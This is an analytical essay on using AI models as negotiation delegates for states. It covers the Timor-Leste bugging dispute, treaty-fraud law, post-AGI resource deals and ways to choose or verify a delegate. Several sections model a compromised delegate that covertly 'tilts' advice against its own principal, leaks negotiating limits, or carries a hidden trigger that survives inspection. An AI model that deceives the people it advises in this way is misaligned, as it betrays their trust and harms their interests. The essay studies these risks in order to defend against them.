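This reasoning could help the victim of a leak, because a ministry may use its delegate to prepare the same kind of advice. But plausibility is only the test for an interim order, and the judges were protecting communications with human lawyers, so they did not have to decide whether a conversation with software deserves the same protection.

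The cases never reached a final judgment. The two countries postponed the September 2014 hearing to seek a settlement, Australia returned the documents in May 2015, and Timor-Leste dropped its case over them the following month. In January 2017, during a separate conciliation over the boundary, Timor-Leste agreed to withdraw the arbitration about the spying and another about a pipeline, according to the South China Morning Post's *East Timor drops bugging claims against Australia*. It also gave notice to end the CMATS treaty. Australia accepted, and the treaty ended that April.

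On 6 March 2018 Australia and Timor-Leste signed a treaty that set a maritime boundary, much of it halfway between their coasts. Timor-Leste will receive 70 per cent of the revenue from extraction at Greater Sunrise if the gas goes by pipeline to Timor-Leste, or 80 per cent if it goes to Australia.

No tribunal ruled on whether the bugging took place, was unlawful or amounted to fraud, or on whether CMATS had ever been invalid. Deakin University's *Australia-East Timor CMATS treaty dead in the water* argues that Australia effectively confirmed its bad faith by agreeing to scrap the treaty. That reads too much into a settlement, because Timor-Leste used the treaty's own termination clause and Australia got two lawsuits dropped in return.

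Australia prosecuted the people who had exposed the alleged operation. Witness K pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence in 2021, and a new government dropped the case against Collaery in 2022. An engineer thinking of telling a foreign ministry about a tilt would have to expect similar treatment.

### Why spying is not clearly enough

Anton thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that a tribunal would have struck down CMATS. He regarded spying on a negotiating partner as deceitful, but was less sure that the deceit had induced Timor-Leste to sign. He also argued that Timor-Leste could challenge the treaty on the grounds that Australia had negotiated in bad faith, or that Australian agents had violated Timorese sovereignty by spying inside the country.

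The Conversation's *Australia and Timor Leste in The Hague* is more sceptical. Since all states spy, it is hard to show that customary law forbids spying. Negotiating in bad faith does breach international law, but it is not on the Convention's exclusive list of grounds for invalidating a treaty. A state that proved bad faith would be entitled to reparation, perhaps including a new negotiation, but the old treaty would not automatically be invalid.

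The sceptical view fits the wording of the Convention better. Ministers in a bugged cabinet room still know what they are signing and what it is worth to them. They are mistaken only in thinking that their discussions are private. The phrase "deceitful proceedings" might cover bugging, but only if a tribunal stretched its meaning. A tilt, unlike bugging, involves a false statement on which the principal relied, so a ruling against Timor-Leste would not have settled a case about a tilt.

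A leak through a hosted delegate would be harder to challenge than a listening device. Anton's argument about sovereignty depends on Australian agents operating in Dili, but the island's officials send their negotiating limits to servers in the neighbour's own territory, where a domestic statute may allow the neighbour to collect them.

### What the state can recover

Before the island can treat the treaty as invalid, it must notify the neighbour and give it time to object. If the neighbour objects, the two states must seek a peaceful settlement. For these grounds, the Convention provides a conciliation procedure that ends in a non-binding report. A binding ruling requires a court or tribunal whose jurisdiction both states have accepted. De Luna acknowledged in 1966 that if the parties found no means of settlement, they would be left in the same position.

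If the island proved fraud, the treaty would be void from the beginning under Article 69. The island could require the neighbour to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed if nobody had acted on the treaty. The neighbour, as the wrongdoer, could not use the same rule to demand its payments back. Article 44 also lets a victim of fraud challenge particular clauses and keep the rest, but only if the other party's consent did not essentially depend on the challenged clauses. The neighbour would never have signed a fishing treaty without a price, so to challenge the price, the island would have to give up the whole treaty.

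Restoration under Article 69 would not repay the island's loss from the tilt, which was $17.5 million a year, or $52.5 million over three years. The baseline for restoration is the position the island would have been in without the treaty. If the other fleet would have paid its $40 million a year, the island is $7.5 million better off than it would have been without the neighbour's treaty. To recover the $52.5 million, the island would need a separate claim that the neighbour had broken international law, and would have to prove what price honest bargaining would have reached.

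Cancelling the treaty might also leave the island worse off, because the other fleet may have gone elsewhere after three years. Timor-Leste faced a similar risk. Anton pointed out that if CMATS had fallen, Timor-Leste would have gone back to the 2002 arrangements, which gave it about 18 per cent of Greater Sunrise instead of half the revenue.

Timor-Leste got a better result largely because companies had not begun production at Greater Sunrise, so the two governments could still redivide the gas there. Timor-Leste could also force Australia into conciliation under the law of the sea, although the commission could not impose a boundary. The 2018 treaty barred both sides from claiming compensation for petroleum already extracted elsewhere in the disputed area.

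Other kinds of performance are harder to reverse. The neighbour can return money but not tuna, and a navy that has scrapped its battleships under a treaty needs years to build new ones. In a treaty with many parties, proof of fraud would release the victim but would not undo what the others had done in reliance on the agreement. About fourteen years passed between the alleged bugging in Dili and the new boundary treaty, and a bargain that permanently divides a shared future might become impossible to reopen much sooner than that.

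## Choosing a delegate for bargains over a shared future

A state can seek better terms when a bad fishing treaty comes up for renewal, but some bargains might offer no second chance. Philosophers and AI researchers have described deals in which states, or groups with different values, would permanently divide the resources of space or set rules that later generations could not change. No government is known to be negotiating such a deal, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming territory in space. But the choice of delegate would matter more in these deals than in any others, because the effects of the delegate's advice could last indefinitely.

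### Trading on different values

Parties with different values often have more to trade than parties who want the same thing. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who cares about farm animals, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to the global poor and doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better. Ord calls this moral trade, trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. As in Nash's model, the outcome depends on what would happen without a deal.

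Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025), applies the idea to space. Suppose most people want a future that is good by ordinary standards, while a smaller group wants to create as much total well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the smaller group every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also share the same resources. If one values only bliss and the other mainly wisdom, they could build a society whose members have both. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect smaller gains when groups value the same thing in incompatible ways, such as when each values worship of a different god.

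States might also make such a deal as insurance. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in AI so large that the winner could take almost all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Both countries value resources by their logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth

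½ ln 10,000 + ½ ln 1 = ln 100

which is the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to split everything equally would give each country 5,000.

Countries have to make this deal early, because one that is almost sure to win has little reason to share. In Forethought's example, both sides prefer an equal split to the gamble only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent.

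### What a compromised delegate could do

A delegate could tilt the insurance deal by misjudging the odds. Suppose it tells its principal that the chance of winning is 30 per cent instead of 50, and both sides bargain on that basis. Nash's rule then picks the principal's share x that maximises

(ln x − 0.3 ln 10,000) × (ln(10,000 − x) − 0.7 ln 10,000)

which comes to about 3,100 units instead of 5,000. Officials could not check the forecast against a market price or past cases, so it might pass for ordinary pessimism. The United States and China would presumably use their own models, but any other state that wanted a share might have to rely on one of theirs.

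The harm depends on what the principal values. By the logarithmic measure, the principal loses about 12 per cent of what it gained by making a deal. If it valued every unit equally, the same change would be a loss of 38 per cent.

When two sides trade because they value different things, a delegate could misrepresent what the other side wants. Suppose the principal places 80 of its 100 points on the Milky Way and 20 on everything else, and the home state does the reverse. Dividing each region in half gives each side 50 points, while giving the principal the Milky Way and the home state everything else gives each side 80. The delegate claims that the home state also prizes the Milky Way, and advises the principal to give up a quarter of it. The principal then gets 60 points, 20 fewer than in the full trade, and the home state gets 85, a gain of only 5. The principal has little reason to be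 suspicious, because it still does better than it would from dividing everything in half.

A leak could reveal what the principal was going to do anyway. Ord notes that Victoria has to trust that Paul was not about to give up meat regardless of the deal, and that contract law cannot help her with this. A home state that had read the principal's plans would know which concessions the principal already intended to make, and could refuse to offer anything in return for them.

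Leaked values can also be used to make threats. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can extract concessions from him by threatening to mistreat animals. If a ministry tells its delegate which outcomes it most wants to prevent, anyone who obtains the conversation learns what to threaten. That information stays useful for as long as the ministry holds the same values, whereas a leaked price is of little use once the deal is done. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value.

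### When there is no next bargain

By the earlier test, a tilt is worthwhile if the gain, g, exceeds the expected loss from exposure, q × L. With L at 1,000 and q at 0.02, the expected loss was 20, so a gain of 5 was too small. But suppose 900 of that 1,000 comes from lost sales of delegates and lost trust in later negotiations. If no later negotiation matters, L falls to 100 and the expected loss to 2, so the same tilt becomes worthwhile. To deter it, the buyer would have to raise the chance of exposure above 5 per cent.

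Exposure also has to come before the settlement becomes irreversible. If half of all exposures would come too late, the chance of timely exposure is 0.01, and the expected loss is 1.

Forethought similarly argues that sanctions and a damaged reputation normally discourage a state from breaking these deals, but lose their force if cheating would make it dominant. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) agrees that a dominant state might stop caring what others think of it, but doubts that a bad reputation would stop mattering entirely, since the state might still prefer prospering among willing partners to ruling over unwilling ones.

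Few lasting bargains would make any party dominant. A government caught cheating on a lunar mining treaty would still have to trade with the countries it cheated. The one-off calculation therefore applies fully only to a settlement that ends the rivalry between the parties, and partly to one that is hard to reopen.

Ordinary mistakes also do more damage in a permanent deal. A clause that loses the principal 5 points a year loses 15 in total if officials find and correct it after three years. If they can never correct it, the loss is worth 5/0.02 = 250 points today, assuming they value each year's points 2 per cent less than the previous year's.

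Taking turns cannot make a one-off deal fair. Ord describes two people who could achieve more by working together, though each slightly prefers to work alone on a favourite project. They can alternate between projects if the choice comes up every week, but if it comes up only once, they need a lottery or a side payment. A delegate could tilt the odds of the lottery or the size of the payment.

The parties could make the bargain less final. Forethought suggests an expiry date, a limit on which resources the deal covers, or an arrangement under which both sides grow in step and retaliate against small violations. The last option works only if each side can see what the other is doing, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. Suppose the parties negotiate their settlement in ten equal instalments. Tilting one instalment gains the home state 0.5 instead of 5. If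 each tilt still carries a 2 per cent chance of exposure, and exposure still means a loss of 100, the expected loss stays at 2. That is more than the gain, so the home state no longer benefits from ordering the tilt.

But instalments undermine a deal that works as insurance. The side that pulls ahead after the third instalment would want to renegotiate the fourth, which an early deal was meant to prevent. A narrower clause could let a party reopen the settlement only if it proved that someone had compromised its delegate. This would keep the insurance, though proof would be as hard to get as it is under treaty law. A version of the argument posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, adds two other safeguards. The parties would have to show that they understood the deal, and a cap would limit the share of future resources they could stake,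 and so how much a tilted delegate could give away.

### Six ways to get advice

A principal preparing for such a bargain has at least six options. The ratings below are rough judgements for a state that does not build frontier models.

| Option | Leak | Tilt | Withdrawal | Loss of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign hosted service | High | High; the provider can target one customer | High | None |
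| Foreign weights frozen on the buyer's own machines | Low if the machines are offline | Moderate; limited to what the provider trained in | Low for the copy it holds | Small at first, growing with age |
| Third-country vendor | Depends on its owners, hosts and suppliers | Depends on the same things | High if it resells another state's model | Moderate |
| Domestic model | Low to foreign states, high to its own government | Low from abroad if nobody built it on foreign weights | Low, apart from chips | Large for most states |
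| Delegate inspected by both sides | Low if each side runs a separate copy | Lower, but a hidden trigger may survive | Low | Small to moderate |
| Human negotiators using AI only for analysis | Limited to what they type in | Moderate, through the analysis | Low | Moderate |

Frozen weights offer the best balance for many buyers, but running them requires expensive machines. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, recommends linking at least 64 AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of domestic machines for sensitive government work at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a download site can close as easily as a hosted service. In July 2026 there were reports that the US government was considering restrictions on access to Chinese open-weight models, so one government might be able to interfere with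 both a buyer's main delegate and its spare.

For cyber defence and public services, Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, with an open-weight model in reserve. For a delegate, this protects a ministry if a supplier withdraws its service, but it doesn't prevent leaks, so the ministry should give its secrets only to the open-weight copy on its own machines.

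A third-country vendor may have hidden owners, as Crypto AG did, or may openly depend on a producer state. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 per cent have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Chipmakers and cloud companies now sell "sovereign" AI to governments. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares this practice to twentieth-century oil concessions, which gave Western companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East. It recommends measuring how much technology the buyer actually receives and tracing where its data goes. A ministry buying a delegate would therefore ask whether it would still have the weights, and staff who could run them, if the vendor left.

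A delegate inspected by both sides has no close precedent. The nearest proposal is Forethought's AI arbiter, which would settle a question the parties agreed on in advance. They would choose a model from a developer they both roughly trusted, agree on the wording and the date, and test the model for fairness beforehand. Forethought concedes that choosing the model and the prompt would itself become a negotiation.

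Two states could adapt this by agreeing on one open-weight model and each running a copy offline. Each would have reason to check the model for a tilt against it. They should not share a machine, because each state's inspectors could then see the negotiating limits the other had entered. Inspection would favour the state with the better auditors, and if one side's companies had built the model, that side might know about a trigger the other could not find.

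Keeping humans in charge of the negotiation is closest to current practice. A ministry might use AI to summarise texts and test drafts, but only its officials would know its negotiating limits. The main drawback is that people can compare only a few possible deals. With 20 issues and three options for each, there are about 3.5 billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect future AI delegates to find far more mutually beneficial deals than people do, because a huge number of them could spend unlimited time searching.

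### A worked choice

Suppose a foreign hosted model would improve the principal's result by 6 points compared with its next best option. There is a 0.2 chance of a tilt, which would cost 5, and a 0.1 chance of a leak, which would cost 25. The expected loss is

0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.5

so the principal comes out 2.5 points ahead and should use the model. If the chance of a leak is 0.3, the expected loss is 8.5 and the principal is 2.5 points worse off. The break-even chance is 0.2. Adding a 0.1 chance of a withdrawal that costs 10 would take off another point and lower the break-even chance to 0.16.

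The principal can also use the model without telling it the disagreement value. The advice would be less useful, so suppose the model now adds only 4 points. A leak would reveal the ministry's interests and questions but not its limit, so suppose the loss from a leak falls from 25 points to 5. The delegate could still lie about the other side's limit, so the loss from the tilt stays at 5.

| Chance of a leak | Net gain if told the disagreement value | Net gain if not told |
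|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | −2.5 | 1.5 |

Under these assumptions, the ministry should withhold its limit whenever the chance of a leak is above 0.1, and the model remains worth using until the chance reaches 0.6. A few careless questions could still reveal the limit indirectly. The ministry could avoid this by asking for advice on a range of limits, such as 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and choosing the relevant answer in-house. It would have to keep asking about all five, because dropping the others would reveal the real one.

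Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, but the calculation shows which errors matter most. Here an error of 0.1 in the chance of a leak changes the result by 2.5 points, while the same error in the chance of a tilt changes it by 0.5. Averages are a better guide for a ministry that negotiates hundreds of deals than for one making a single permanent settlement. The second ministry might reasonably give up a point or two of expected gain to avoid the worst outcome.

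Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat the decision as one of degree. In their model, a country chooses how open to be to foreign AI, from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation. The benefits of openness O grow ever more slowly, as b ln(1 + kO), while the cost of exposure rises steadily, as rO. Leaving aside the weights a country puts on each, the best level is where one more unit of openness adds as much benefit as risk:

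bk/(1 + kO) = r, so O = b/r − 1/k

If b is 0.5, k is 4 and r is 0.8, the best level is about 0.38. If the risk doubles, the best level falls to about 0.06. A ministry could use the same reasoning to decide how many of its files to give a foreign delegate. But some files are more dangerous than others, so withholding the one page containing the ministry's limit could protect it more than withholding half the archive.

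### What could make a producer state's promises credible

Buyers would need fewer precautions if they could trust the home state. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access like those for energy supplies. The home state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its allies before imposing a restriction, exempt them where possible and offer remedies if it cut them off.

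Buyers have reason to doubt such a promise. In January 2025 the Biden administration gave 18 close allies preferential treatment under new export rules for chips and model weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rules in May, before their main obligations took effect. Patell and Guest use the term "type shift problem" for the general difficulty that a government's intentions can change, often because different people take charge.

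A guarantee would be more credible if the buyer could enforce it without the home state's help. For example, the provider could deposit a copy of the weights with a custodian in another country, who would release it to the buyer if the service stopped. Companies already make similar arrangements for the source code of software they depend on. The home state would have to permit the export at the start, while relations were good. Even then, the guarantee would protect the buyer only against withdrawal of the service. It would not stop the home state from reading a ministry's conversations, which would give that state a reason to keep the service running.

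Patell and Guest mainly ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but much of their analysis also applies to a promise not to tilt delegates. They argue that money spent in advance proves little, because a state that planned to break its word would spend it too. By that reasoning, a home state that built an impressive inspection centre for foreign buyers might be honest or might be trying to deceive them.

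A deposit that the home state would lose by cheating is more persuasive. If the state put F in escrow with a third party, an order to cheat would benefit it only if the gain g exceeded q(L + F). With q at 0.02 and L at 100, the deposit needed to deter cheating would have to be above 150 for a gain of 5, and above 2,400 for a gain of 50. Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips in a country the United States does not control. Americans could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment.

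They also identify several problems with escrow. A sum that seems enormous today could look trivial to a state that powerful AI had made much richer, and a dominant state might take its deposit back by force. A state could also wait to cheat until it had recovered its deposit. Using escrow for delegates adds another problem, because the custodian would have to decide whether a delegate had been tilted.

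Patell and Guest also propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents where developers set out how their models should behave. They think this would send a useful signal even if people could get around it, especially if changing the document required a public process and removing the principle triggered an audit. A buyer of delegates would need more specific wording, such as a rule against misleading a customer on any government's behalf, because it is debatable whether bad advice about tuna violates sovereignty.

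Such a rule would work only if developers could train models to follow it reliably, which they cannot yet do. If they could, a model would refuse a hidden line of instructions to tilt the delegate. The provider would have to retrain the model or replace it, which takes more people and raises the chance of exposure. The rule would not affect leaks.

Buyers would also have to verify that the model answering them was the one that followed the specification. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo this kind of training, and that the technology for checking is still immature. A ministry running its own copy could at least compare the model file's digital fingerprint with one that independent auditors had published. A customer of a hosted service would have to rely on the provider or on special hardware.

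Treaty-following AI, which Patell and Guest mention as a similar idea, would tie a model's behaviour to an international agreement. A producer state and its customers could sign a treaty against tilting delegates, and providers could train their models to obey it. This would be harder to abandon than a company's own specification, because the producer state could not lawfully change the treaty alone. To make it credible, the parties would have to agree on who interpreted the treaty and let each other inspect both the training and the copies in use. Such a delegate would also hold its own principal to treaties, which a ministry might not welcome if it wanted help with an aggressive reading of its obligations.

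### What caution costs

A buyer that takes precautions gives something up even if no one tries to compromise its delegate. In the experiments by Anthropic and by Liang and Xu, weaker models struck worse deals. If a domestic model is 6 points worse than a foreign one, a principal that chooses the domestic model loses 6 points for certain to avoid an expected loss of 3.5.

A principal could lose much more by choosing a weak delegate in a bargain over a shared future. In the Milky Way example, the principal would get 50 points with a weak delegate that failed to notice the trade, compared with 60 with the tilted delegate. A principal whose values differ greatly from the other side's should therefore put more weight on capability. If both sides want the same resources for incompatible purposes, they can gain little from trade and the result depends mostly on who gets the larger share, so the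 principal should put more weight on avoiding a tilt.

Waiting for a safer delegate is also risky. If one side's chance of winning the AI race rose from 50 to 95 per cent while the other spent years building its own model, the equal split in Forethought's example would no longer be available.

Few states could close the gap by spending more. Britain has strong AI researchers, but its national supercomputer, Isambard-AI, uses about 5 megawatts of power, compared with roughly 130 to 180 for a frontier training cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a determined state can build a model about as good as last year's best. Such a model may be good enough for reading documents and checking a foreign delegate's calculations, but a counterparty with this year's best model would still have the advantage.

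A domestic delegate may also be too loyal. Yew and colleagues report that South Koreans began developing their own language models partly because OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed with Japan, which contradicts their government's position. A model that always repeated that position might be popular at home, but it would prepare a negotiator badly for talks with Japan.

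The more serious danger is that the buyer's own government captures the delegate. Yew and colleagues cite a warning that governments may use the language of digital sovereignty to disguise tighter control over their people. The officials who instruct a delegate are supposed to represent the whole country, but in a permanent settlement they could ask for terms that suit themselves, such as a guaranteed share for the ruling party or rules that future voters could not repeal. A foreign provider might refuse to help with this, or its model might object because of its training. A domestic provider that depended on the same government for its licence would find it harder to refuse.

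Moorhouse and MacAskill add that bargaining can satisfy many different values only if the people who hold them take part, and that concentrated power excludes most of those people. A country could reduce this danger by making ministers deposit the delegate's instructions and records with a parliamentary committee, which would read them before voting on the settlement. The committee would have to protect those records from foreign spies as carefully as the ministry did.
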